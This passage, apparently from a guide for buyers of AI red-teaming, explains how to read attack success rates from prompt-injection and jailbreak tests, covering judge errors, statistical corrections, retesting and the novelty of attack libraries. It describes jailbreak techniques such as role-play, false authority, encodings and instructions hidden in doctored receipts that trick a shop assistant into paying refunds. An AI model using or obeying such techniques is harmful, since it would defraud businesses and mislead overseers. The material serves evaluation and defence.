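The model's developer could advertise the 0.1% figure, and the attack tool's developer could advertise the 78%. Much of the gap arises because Gray Swan trained Shade on the same 40 scenarios, using earlier Claude models, and gave it 200 attempts at each. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test, because real attackers usually can't practise on the exact target and risk detection if they keep trying. But Anthropic also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

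The successes in the Shade test were unevenly spread too. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success, 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios would almost certainly have breached them all, but nine were never breached. A buyer whose use of the model resembles those nine has much less to worry about than one whose use resembles the easiest scenarios, but buyers can't tell from the 9.26% or the 78% which scenarios those were.

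The choice of test can reverse a ranking. On the benchmark, Fable 5.1 did better than Claude Opus 5, with an attack success rate of 1.0% against 4.8% after 15 attempts. But in the Shade coding test without detectors, 2.68% of attempts succeeded on Opus 5 and 9.26% on Fable 5.1. A company choosing between the two models would need to decide which test is closer to its own situation.

Inferring a trend by comparing these results with those for Opus 4.5 would be just as wrong. After ten attempts, the attack success rate was 33.6% for Opus 4.5 on the older benchmark and 0.7% for Fable 5.1 on the newer one, but Gray Swan had changed the scenarios and attacks. In the coding tests, the share of scenarios breached within 200 attempts seems to have risen from 10% to 78%, but a stronger attacker could explain some or all of that rise.

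### High rates as advertisements for attackers

A firm that sells red teaming has a reason to publish high attack success rates, since they suggest that its testers or software can break things others can't. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and VentureBeat reports that the jailbreak success rate rose from a baseline of 4.3% to 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. VentureBeat takes this as evidence that defences weaken under sustained attack.

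That may be right, but a conversation gives the attacker several messages, so the higher rate could reflect better attacks, more chances or both. Repeating the baseline attack 35 times would also raise 4.3% to 78.5% if all the goals were equally hard. They rarely are, so repetition would probably raise the rate less in practice. A buyer still needs to see a baseline with the same number of messages, the list of goals and the definition of success before crediting the rise to Promptfoo's method.

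VentureBeat reports that testing by two security firms, SPLX and NeuralTrust, found a "raw" attack success rate of 89% against GPT-5, and that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching. It doesn't give the number of goals or attempts, or explain what "raw" means or how two firms arrived at one figure. OpenAI may have fixed the underlying weakness, or it may have blocked the particular prompts the firms used. A retest with newly written attacks would help show which.

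A high attack success rate is weak evidence of a vendor's skill unless other attackers have tried the same goals on the same system. A superficial vendor will probably report a low rate, so a low rate is equally weak evidence that the system is safe.

### Low rates as advertisements for defences

AI developers and sellers of security filters have the opposite incentive. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a 1% attack success rate for Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude read and act on web pages. The rate comes from tests against an attacker that adapts and combines known techniques, and the article treats it as a meaningful risk.

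Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card describes a test of the extension in which an attacker gets 100 attempts in each environment. The rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number the model encounters. If the 1% comes from that test, it could mean that one attack in a hundred worked in each environment, so that a persistent attacker always got through, or that every attack worked in one environment out of a hundred and none worked anywhere else.

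A rate of zero doesn't have this problem, because if no attempt succeeds, no goal succeeds either. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* reports such a result for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. How much that result shows depends on where the attacks came from. Anthropic says in its September 2026 card that it developed the attacks for its browser tests against an older model, Opus 4.7, and then used them on newer ones. If the earlier test of Opus 5 worked the same way, the zero shows that attacks found on an older model failed, but it doesn't rule out success by someone who adapts to Opus 5. In the Shade coding test, where the attacker had at least practised on the same scenarios, it breached 27 of 40 when Opus 5 ran without injection detectors and 11 of 40 with them.

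A 0% attack success rate can also depend on the model's settings. VentureBeat's comparison table lists a 0% rate for Opus 4.5 operating a computer, even after 200 attempts. Anthropic obtained that result with extended thinking switched on, which makes the model reason at length before it acts. With standard thinking and no extra safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 28.6%. A customer who turns off extended thinking to save time or money can't rely on the 0% result.

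Buyers can't avoid these problems by ranking developers on their published rates. According to a VentureBeat comparison of documents from 2026, Anthropic reported Opus 4.8's results for several different numbers of attempts and in four kinds of use. OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 on known attacks in one kind of use, and Google published no prompt injection test for Gemini 3.

### Using a rate to track change

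Vendors still have a reasonable case for publishing a simple number. Most customers won't read thousands of transcripts, but they can compare a rate from one version of a product to the next. Anthropic presents its results to show "meaningful progress, not to claim the problem is solved". A shop that runs the same 200 fraud attempts after every update could learn from the rate that a new model had broken one of its protections, even if it learned little about fraud in general.

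Attack success rates are comparable only if the goals, attacks, number of attempts, judge and settings stay the same. For example, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a July success rate of 2.0% for attacks on Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts. In September, Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts, but by then it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its results and switched on classifiers that can pass a risky request to an older model.

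When Anthropic changed the benchmark, it tested Opus 5 again, so Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 can be compared on the same September test. Fable 5.1's rate on that test was about a fifth of Opus 5's. Comparing Fable 5.1's September rate of 1.0% with Opus 5's July rate of 2.0% would wrongly suggest that the risk had only halved. A vendor that changes its test for a client should also run the new test on the client's previous version.

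The classifiers also make it less clear which system the rate describes, because the older model handled 23% of Fable 5.1's test runs. Anthropic checked whether this affected the results and found success rates of 0.06% for the older model's runs and 0.07% for Fable 5.1's own. There were only five successful attacks in total, so the check could have missed a moderate difference.

Even a careful tester can change a setting by accident. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests labelled "without thinking" had in fact run with thinking on, because the default had changed for newer Claude models. Anthropic disclosed the error and corrected the results. A vendor might never notice such an error if it records only the settings it chose and not the defaults.

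A rate can also change by chance. In the Shade test of Claude Sonnet 5 with thinking off, the number of breached scenarios rose from 4 to 7 out of 40 when injection detectors were switched on. The attempt-level rates were 0.15% and 0.20%, or about 12 and 16 successes in 8,000 attempts each, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Likewise, if the shop's fraud test produces eight payments in spring and five in autumn, out of 200 attempts each time, the shop can't conclude that its assistant has improved.

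A repeated test also loses value if its contents leak into the system's training. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a development team that includes a test in a new model's training data without the testers' knowledge. The score improves because the model has seen the questions, although the procedure hasn't changed. The shop's vendor could keep part of its fraud list secret so that neither the shop nor its AI supplier can train on it. The vendor could also add new attacks as a separate set with its own attack success rate.

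### The facts a rate needs

Chouldechova and colleagues found that published research often defines ASR ambiguously and omits the code for calculating it. The table lists what a buyer needs to know before using a rate, with an invented example of how the shop's vendor might supply that information.

| Fact | Entry in the shop's report |
|---|---|
| Count and unit | 8 of 200 goals succeeded (4%) |
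| Goals | Refunds not owed, modelled on the fraud team's cases from the past year |
| What counts as success | A payment in the ledger with no matching return |
| Judge | A script that reads the ledger, with every success checked by hand |
| Attack method | Messages and receipts written by two testers, not adjusted after failures |
| Attempts and combination rule | One attempt per goal |
| Attacker's access | A customer account, with no sight of the assistant's instructions |
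| System and settings | The production version of 3 March, with filters on and all settings listed, including defaults |
| Baseline | Plain requests with no disguise, one attempt each: 2 of 200 |
| Results by type of goal | Doctored receipts 7 of 50, chat messages 1 of 150 |

Doctored receipts, in the last row, worked 14% of the time on the first try, so the shop shouldn't rely on the overall rate of 4%, even if that seems tolerable. A fraudster can also upload more than one receipt, so the shop would want to know how often repeated attempts succeed. VentureBeat advises buyers to ask for rates after 50 and 200 attempts, though the shop could choose a number based on how many receipts a customer can upload before its staff notice.

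If the vendor also provides the log of every attempt, the shop can recalculate the rate under a different rule or remove goals it considers harmless. Without that log, the shop may have to pay for the test again. Chouldechova and colleagues faced a similar problem and had to run their own experiments because existing records were too coarse for their analysis.

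## Checking findings: judging errors and reproducibility

A log of every attempt records what the system did, but a judge has to decide which attempts succeeded. Two judges can read the same log and reach very different attack success rates. Even when they agree, the buyer needs to know whether a successful attack would work again and whether a fix has stopped it.

### Rules, models and people as judges

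The simplest judge is a keyword rule. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that Microsoft's PyRIT began with rules that looked for a password in the output, or for the word "Sorry" as a sign of refusal. Such rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they easily misclassify responses. The "Sorry" rule would record a refusal if the online shop's assistant apologised for a delay and then paid a fraudulent refund, and a successful attack if the assistant declined without apologising.

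A rule may also check for something narrower than the buyer assumes. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a rule for a well-known role-play jailbreak that counts the attack as successful only if the reply contains a marker the prompt specifies, so a model that plays along but leaves out the marker passes. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that scored 0% on every model under a text-matching judge, but up to 43% under another judge.

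Microsoft's team switched to language models as judges, which can follow the meaning of a reply. According to Song, these judges sometimes marked off-topic replies, or harmless ones that sounded dangerous, as harmful. They also missed harmful content when it came with disclaimers and polite wording. To find out how often the judges made these errors, the team had people label several hundred replies and compared those labels with the judges' verdicts.

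Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* gives results for ten versions of these judges. The best agreed with the human labels 83% of the time. The table compares two that use the same model, GPT-4o, with different questions. The last column is calculated from Microsoft's published figures.

| What the judge asks | Agreement with people | Real successes it catches | Failures it counts as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
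| Did the model refuse? If not, count a success | 83% | 96% | 28% |
| Did the attack achieve its objective? | 81% | 70% | 8% |

The two judges are almost equally accurate overall, but the first reports many more false successes and the second misses many more real ones. A third judge used the same model and temperature as the second but agreed with people only 74% of the time, presumably because its instructions differed. A buyer therefore learns very little from being told only that GPT-4o was the judge.

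Human labels are usually the standard for testing other judges, but people disagree too, especially about contested harms such as stereotyping. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning until someone has defined success. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of model judges, people labelled a reply harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions wouldn't work. A chemist asked whether the same instructions were dangerous might say no. Success rates based on these two kinds of label would measure different things, even though neither labeller was careless.

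### How errors change the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true attack success rate is a, the rate a vendor can expect to report is:

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 attempts to get refunds from the shop's assistant, and 2% of them really succeed. The judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, so it counts 18 of the 20 real successes and 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The vendor then reports a success rate of 6.7%, but 49 of the 67 reported successes (about 73%) are false.

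When few attacks succeed, a judge that is wrong about only one failure in twenty can overstate the success rate because there are so many failures. At a true rate of 2%, a vendor whose judges had the error rates in Microsoft's table would report about 30% using the first judge and 10% using the second. At high true rates, judges understate the rate instead, since there are more successes to miss. The judge in the shop example overstates any true rate below 33% and understates any above it.

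A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores every system. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally safe systems, on each of which half of all attacks succeed. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, but the expected scores are 0.46 and 0.60 because its mix of mistakes differs between the two. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of real successes on the first system and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, compared with 90% and 30% on the second.

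Real judges have shown the same problem. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a team whose judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. The same team's rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whereas a ChatGPT judge put it at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. A buyer choosing the safer of the two models would have picked Haiku using the first judge and Sonnet using the second.

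The attack can also cause judging errors. Some jailbreaks add strings of nonsense to a request, and the judge may mistake the confused replies for successes. In the Llama 2 study that compared one reply with 392, Huang and colleagues found that their judge had counted replies as successes when they contained only a special end-of-text or unknown-word marker. They had to filter these out.

False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge has a 5% false positive rate and its errors are independent, a goal that the attack never achieves has a 64% chance of being marked as achieved at least once in 20 attempts. The share of goals reported as achieved can therefore be mostly judging error. Song adds that PyRIT's multi-turn attacks end when the judge reports success, so a false positive can stop an attack before it finds a real weakness.

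### One scanner, different judges

In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of judge affects results from Garak, a widely used scanner. They ran 25 of its attack categories against Mistral-Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category in each scan, which produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. They then had different judges score the same replies.

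The researchers compared verdicts from Garak's own judges, most of which are rules, with verdicts from the language model Grok 4.1, which used the same general instructions for every category. They treated a category as unstable if the two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies. By that standard, 22 of the 25 categories were unstable, and in six of them the verdicts differed on more than half the replies.

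Disagreement between judges doesn't show which one is right, so the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the unstable categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges matched these reference labels 72% of the time and Grok 89%, but agreement varied widely between categories.

| Attack category | Garak's own judge | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to support false claims | 2% | 94% |
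| Getting the model to write malware | 21% | 95% |
| Getting the model to repeat training text | 88% | 79% |
| Getting the model to discuss controversial topics | 51% | 60% |
| All 22 unstable categories | 72% | 89% |

Garak's judge was right 2% of the time in the first category, so reversing its verdicts would make it right 98% of the time. The judge and GPT-5.2 therefore probably defined success differently. Garak's judges did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every rule with a model would be a mistake.

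Cost is a weak reason for a vendor not to improve its judges. Replacing only the judges whose replacement would improve accuracy most raised accuracy to 88.6% and added $1.66 to a scan that cost under $15. Replacing all of them raised accuracy to 89.3% and added $5.25.

Erez and colleagues also estimate that a category's score could shift by up to 33 percentage points either way, depending on the judge. They calculate the range from how often Grok and GPT-5.2 disagree. If the two disagree on a third of replies and Grok's score is 40%, the range runs from about 7% to 73%. This is a worst case, since the score moves that far only if all the disagreements go in the same direction, and some will usually cancel out.

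The 89% measures agreement with another model, GPT-5.2, so it is only as reliable as GPT-5.2's labels. To check them, the study's first author alone labelled 200 replies and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. GPT-5.2 had counted ten failures as successes and missed four successes. This level of agreement supports the overall finding that Garak's judges needed improvement. But 200 replies across 25 categories is about eight per category, too few to confirm GPT-5.2's labels in any one category.

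### When judges agree and are wrong

In Erez and colleagues' test, the majority verdict of three models was 88% accurate, slightly worse than Grok alone, so a vendor may not be able to replace human labelling by having several models vote.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, researchers attacked four openly available models with five methods and used a model judge to pick out the apparent successes. People then labelled 6,642 of these replies and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper seems to have swapped its percentages for harmful and harmless. Four other judges, tested on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, did only slightly better than chance on average. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong.

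Judges would do better than this on a complete log, because the researchers labelled only replies that one judge had already counted as successes. That removed most of the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. But a list of findings is selected in the same way, so a buyer sees only the apparent successes, where model judges are least reliable.

The study also shows how a judge's mistakes can inflate an attack's success rate. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request and keeps a reply that the judge labels harmful. With that many attempts, a false positive is likely even if the judge rarely makes one. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest once the researchers corrected for false positives. They recommend collecting several apparent successes for each goal instead of stopping at the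 first.

### Correcting a rate

If a vendor knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the reported rate to the true one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the notation above, it is:

a = (reported ASR − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

For the shop, this gives (6.7% − 5%) ÷ (90% − 5%), which is 2%. The vendor has to estimate the TPR and FPR by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample of replies, called a calibration set.

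The correction removes bias but can leave a lot of uncertainty. If the calibration set contains 100 real successes and 100 failures, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from zero to about 6.5%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about the judge. The corrected rate would be about 3% if the judge's true FPR were 4%, but below 1% if it were 6%. More human labels, especially on failures, would narrow the interval, but further attacks on the assistant would barely change it. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a small calibration set and using it to decide which kind of reply to label next.

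*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether a rate is corrected and publishing the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. It also recommends justifying the use of one calibration set for several models, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Using one set before and after a repair needs the same justification. If the shop's developers tell the assistant to apologise more often, a judge that treats apologies as refusals will report fewer successful attacks even if the refunds continue.

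When successes are rare, the shop's vendor can take the simpler option of checking all 67 apparent successes against the payment ledger and throwing out the 49 false ones. It would still need to check a sample of the other 933 attempts, because the judge missed two real refunds.

### Why a real success may not happen again

A correct verdict shows that an attack worked once, but the same attack may fail next time because the model's output is partly random. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most, but not all, of this randomness. Erez and colleagues chose this setting and still expected the services they used to access the models to cause some variation between runs.

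The model may also have changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only openly available models, partly because companies often update or withdraw their own models without notice. If the shop rents its model, an attack that worked on Monday might fail on Friday even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

Earlier messages also affect how an assistant responds. An assistant that has spent ten turns discussing a damaged parcel may accept a receipt that it would question in a new chat. If it remembers customers between chats, it will respond differently to a tester's old account than to a colleague's new one.

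Tools and retrieved data can also make findings hard to reproduce. Once the doctored receipt has produced a refund, the order system may mark the order as refunded and reject a second request. A tester who repeats the attack on the same order would then see it fail and might wrongly conclude that the assistant resisted. If someone has edited the returns policy since the assistant consulted it, the original attack may depend on text that no longer exists.

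### Replaying, repeating and reproducing

Vendors may use the word "reproduced" for three different checks.

Replaying a log means reviewing the recorded messages, replies and tool calls without running the system again. It can show that the judge misread a reply, or that the refund in the report matches one in the ledger, but not whether the attack still works.

Repeating the attack means sending the same input to the same system, with the orders and accounts reset to their starting state. Repeated runs show how often the attack works, as with the receipt that succeeded in 6 of 20 tries. But if the original tester repeats the attack from their own account, its success may still depend on a hidden advantage, such as a permission that ordinary customers lack.

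Independent reproduction means someone else starts from the written finding, sets up their own account and tries to get the same result. A success shows that the finding describes everything the attack needs. A failure is harder to interpret, because the description may be incomplete, the system may have changed, or the attack may work only occasionally.

All three depend on records that the vendor has to make at the time. For the shop, each finding should include:

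- the exact messages and files in order, with any earlier conversation
- the model version, the owner's instructions, the filters and all settings, including defaults
- the documents the system retrieved, and its tool calls with their results
- the state of the account and order before the attack
- the date and time of each attempt
- the full reply and any effect outside the chat, such as the ledger entry
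- the judge, including a model judge's version, instructions and temperature
- the number of attempts, with the failures as well as the successes

If an outside vendor can't see the model version or the assistant's instructions, the shop has to supply them. The judge's settings are also worth recording. Microsoft treats a judge with a new prompt or temperature as a different judge and measures its accuracy separately.

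### Retesting after a repair

After the shop repairs the receipt problem, the attack may still work even if the vendor uploads the receipt 20 more times without getting a refund. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) treats jailbreak tests as binomial trials, like tosses of a weighted coin. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)^20.

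If an attack fails all 20 attempts in a retest, the retest rules out success rates above about 14% at 95% confidence, because an attack that works about 14% of the time has a 5% chance of failing all 20. (A two-sided interval, which divides the 5% between both ends, reaches 17%.) The retest does not rule out lower rates. An attack that works 10% of the time has a 12% chance of failing all 20 attempts.

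| Attempts, none successful | Highest rate still possible at 95% confidence | Chance of missing an attack that works 10% of the time | Chance of missing one that works 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 12% | 82% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 299 | 1% | almost 0% | 5% |

If the original receipt fails in all 20 retests, the shop can be almost certain that something has changed. The receipt first worked in 6 of 20 tries, and if its true success rate were still 30%, the chance of 20 straight failures would be less than one in a thousand. But a repair that only cut the rate to 5% would pass the same retest 36% of the time.

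The vendor can check whether the repair stopped the attack by running the same attack on a copy of the assistant without the repair. If the attack now fails there too, the model's supplier may have changed something, and the weakness could return with the next update.

What the 14% means also depends on which receipts are tried. Uploading the original receipt 20 times gives an upper limit on how often that receipt works. To limit the share of differently worded receipts that work, the tester can upload 20 of them once each, as long as they are a fair sample of what a fraudster would write. The shop needs this second limit more, since a fraudster can change the wording.

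Judging errors also affect retests. If a judge misses 10% of real successes, the upper bound on the attack's success rate after 20 attempts with no recorded success rises from about 14% to 15.5%. Checking the ledger avoids this problem. A hard limit in the payment software is even easier to test, because testers don't have to estimate how often attacks on the language model succeed.

### An attack that worked only once

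The shop's developers would often be wrong to close a finding just because nobody can repeat it. A fraudulent refund confirmed in the ledger shows that the fraud is possible, even if it never happens again. An attack that works once in a thousand attempts has a 98% chance of failing all 20 attempts in a retest, yet a fraudster with simple software could send thousands of requests. A single failure can also cause lasting harm, since the shop can't take back a customer's address after its assistant has given it to a stranger.

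A single success is weak evidence of how often an attack works. One refund in 200 attempts gives an observed rate of 0.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.8%. The vendor should report the refund as confirmed and its frequency as largely unknown.

The case is weaker when the only evidence is a judge's verdict on text. With the error rates in the earlier example, 73% of such verdicts would be false, so someone needs to read the reply before anyone tries to repeat the attack. If the tester kept no log, the shop can't tell a rare success from a mistake. This problem is especially common with crowdsourced reports. With a log and a ledger entry, the shop can fix the weakness without waiting for a second refund.

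## Public jailbreaks and newly discovered attacks

Even a finding with a full log and a matching ledger entry may be one the online shop could have obtained for almost nothing. Researchers and hobbyists publish jailbreaks, and free scanners will send them to any system. A buyer who pays for expert work needs to know which of the vendor's attacks were already public and what the vendor added to them.

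### Building an attack library

An attack library usually keeps harmful requests separate from the techniques that disguise them. Its makers collect techniques from research papers, code repositories and forums, turn each one into a template with a blank, and fill the blank with requests from a standard list. Combining 20 templates with 50 requests gives 1,000 attacks without anyone having to write each one.

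MLCommons (2026), a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, plans to write the attacks in its jailbreak benchmark as code so that others can regenerate and check them. It also plans to revise its classification of attack techniques as new ones appear. Version 0.5 of the benchmark applied attack techniques to potentially harmful prompts and graded the replies by the same rules as an ordinary safety test. According to MLCommons, the difference between a model's results on the two tests shows how much the techniques weaken it. Gray Swan (2026) finds new techniques through public jailbreak challenges in a community of more than 23,000 red-teamers and uses these techniques to develop benchmarks.

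A vendor can easily make a scanner's output look like original research by discarding the failed attacks, renaming the scanner's categories, and writing a paragraph on business impact for each successful one. Using a scanner is reasonable if the vendor labels the results and prices them accordingly, but OWASP's warning signs include passing off stock attacks as original work. The shop might notice that the attacks never mention orders or refunds, that each is a single message, or that the vendor sent thousands of them between midnight and six.

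### Four levels of novelty

"New" can describe very different amounts of work. The table applies four levels to the shop's assistant.

| Level | What the tester did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Copied text | Sent a published prompt unchanged | A well-known role-play prompt, pasted into the chat |
| Adapted text | Kept the published idea but rewrote it for the target | The same role-play, set at a returns desk |
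| New combination | Joined known techniques in a way nobody had published | The returns-desk role-play, translated and hidden in a receipt |
| New mechanism | Exploited a weakness that no published technique uses | A way to make the file reader mark a customer's text as written by staff |

An attack's level depends on when it is used as well as on the work behind it. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which refines a string of characters, was a new kind of jailbreak in 2023, but a vendor that runs it today is using a public tool.

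A higher-level finding isn't always more useful to the buyer. The shop would rather know about an adapted receipt attack that triggers refunds than a new mechanism that makes the assistant swear. But the levels indicate what the vendor did for its fee, and a vendor that charges for research should be able to say which level each finding belongs to.

### The FAR.AI leaderboard

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, published a test in July 2026 of how far mostly public techniques get against leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources and a few developed in house:

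- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request, for example as the missing part of a document
- 21 additions that support it, such as a persona or a false claim of authority
- 17 transformations that disguise it, such as an encoding or an image of the text
- 6 fixed follow-up messages to send after the first reply

These blocks allow more than 100 million valid combinations, of which the researchers tried 1,500. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500 using their sense of what tends to work. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies roughly evenly.

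The harmful requests came from five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber), with 72 in each. Sending every request with every combination would have cost too much, so the researchers used three rounds. A combination first had to succeed on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on at least 12 of 24 different ones. The researchers then tested the combinations that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in that domain. Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 54 of the 72 (75%). The table counts each combination once, even if it was universal in several domains.

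| Model | Universal, of 1,000 random combinations | Universal, of 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200, if one exists |

The counts understate the expert's advantage because the expert's set was half the size. An expert combination was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert achieved this by repeatedly using a few blocks that raised the success rate and leaving out others that did nothing or made attacks worse. None of the techniques were new, so a report full of familiar techniques can still reflect real skill.

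But the expert and the software mostly succeeded in the same places. Timm and colleagues ranked the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five domains by success rate, once for the random attacks and once for the expert's. The rank correlation was 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. They conclude that the expert improved attacks on weak points that random search had already exposed, but didn't uncover different ones.

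The test's design limits that conclusion. The red-teamer had to use the same 67 blocks as the software, so the test couldn't show whether an expert without that restriction would find a new mechanism. Comparing results by domain would also miss differences within a domain, since two unrelated weaknesses in the cyber safeguards both count as "cyber". A buyer who wants to know which domains are weak would still have gotten nearly the same answer from random search, without an expert choosing each combination.

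The zeros for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have a similar limit, because they show only that the models resist the attacks in the library tested. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which they consider more expensive but particularly effective against well-defended models. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies reports success against every system tested, although the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours on some models.

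Judging errors probably made the counts too low. In a check against 600 human labels, the automated judge missed 23.6% of real successes and counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those error rates held for every attack, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and fall below the threshold.

The costs also depend on the method. The $58 figure is what the researchers spent on the random search divided by the 63 jailbreaks it found, and it assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 at $24. An appendix to the full report gives $206 for the same model and domain because it accounts for near-duplicates and for the attacker's need to confirm that one jailbreak is reliable. The announcement also says the $58 attack works in every domain, but Timm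 and colleagues required success in only one domain, and they found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5.

### Why copied prompts do worse

Timm and colleagues rewrote most of the public prompts they used. They expect exact copies to be less effective because AI companies patch attacks that circulate widely, but the mechanism behind an attack can still work in new wording. For example, a company can train its model to refuse a famous role-play prompt without making it any better at refusing the same request in a different story. This expectation is not a measured result, but it fits David C's warning about filters that block known phrases.

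Whether the attacks were public or new also affects how a buyer should read a clean report. If the vendor only pasted in famous prompts, those prompts may have failed because the model's maker had seen them before. The buyer would learn more from ten rewritten versions of one technique than from ten copies of old prompts.

### Measuring distance from known attacks

The simplest way to measure an attack's novelty is to compare its text with a collection of known prompts. Software can count the phrases that the attack shares with each prompt, which works well for finding copies. It can catch paraphrases better by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how close the lists are.

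Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured novelty as distance from their starting prompts, public benchmark patterns and known families of attack. Their software altered known attacks over many rounds and found 47 weaknesses in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model, of which they classed 12 as novel. When they dropped a rule that the attacks had to differ from one another, it found 39, of which 6 were novel. The total fell by 17% while the novel findings fell by half, so a buyer who saw only the totals would have underestimated the loss of novel findings.

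A vendor can easily defeat a count of shared phrases by asking a language model to paraphrase the whole library. A comparison of meanings is less affected by synonyms, but changing the story may be enough to defeat it. A play about a stockbroker and a radio script about a fortune teller have different meanings, yet both use role-play to get the bank's chatbot to name shares. A vendor can therefore increase the measured distance between texts without finding a new attack.

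### Counting distinct attacks

Instead of comparing texts, a buyer can compare the techniques in them. Timm and colleagues measure the overlap between two attacks as the number of techniques they share divided by the number of different techniques in the pair. They ignore any technique that every attack uses. Suppose the shop's vendor reports four successful receipt attacks:

| Attack | Techniques |
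|---|---|
| A | Hidden text, false authority, encoding |
| B | Hidden text, false authority, translation |
| C | Hidden text, false authority, text as an image |
| D | Role-play, follow-up message |

Any two of A, B and C share two techniques out of four, so their overlap is 0.5. D shares no techniques with the others, so its overlap with each is 0. Every attack has an overlap of 1 with itself.

For n equally reliable attacks, the effective number of distinct ones is:

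n² ÷ (sum of the overlaps between every attack and every attack, including itself)

Each of the four attacks overlaps fully with itself, which adds 4 to the total. The three overlapping pairs add 3, because each 0.5 counts in both directions. The total is 7, so the effective number of attacks is 16 ÷ 7, or about 2.3. It would be 1 if all four used the same techniques and 4 if none shared any. When attacks differ in reliability, Timm and colleagues give more weight to those more likely to pass their tests.

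The researchers use the result to correct their cost estimates. If four attacks amount to 2.3 distinct ones, the redundancy factor is 4 ÷ 2.3, or about 1.75, and they multiply the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak by that factor. They reason that several near-copies of one attack are harder to find than the same number of attacks spread across different techniques.

In its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), FAR.AI added the random and expert results together and reported 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals are not adjusted for overlap. Near-duplicates probably inflate the expert's count more than the random one, since the red-teamer kept returning to the same proven techniques.

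A vendor can inflate this measure by adding techniques that do nothing. If it adds six different useless techniques, two each to A, B and C, each pair shares two techniques out of eight, and the effective number rises from 2.3 to 2.9. Rewording can also raise the number if the person labelling the techniques counts "a manager approved this" and "head office approved this" separately, when both are false authority. The shop can remove the techniques one at a time, rerun the attack several times after each removal, and count only those that change the success rate. This takes more testing, so it makes sense only for findings that the vendor wants extra money for.

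Another check is whether one fix stops both the scanner's attack and the vendor's supposedly new one. If it does, they probably exploit the same weakness, even if they look different. The fix has to be narrow, because a hard limit in the payment software would block every kind of refund fraud and make unrelated attacks seem the same. It also can't be a phrase filter, since a vendor could reword the attack to get past it and then claim to have found something new.

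### The value of recycled attacks

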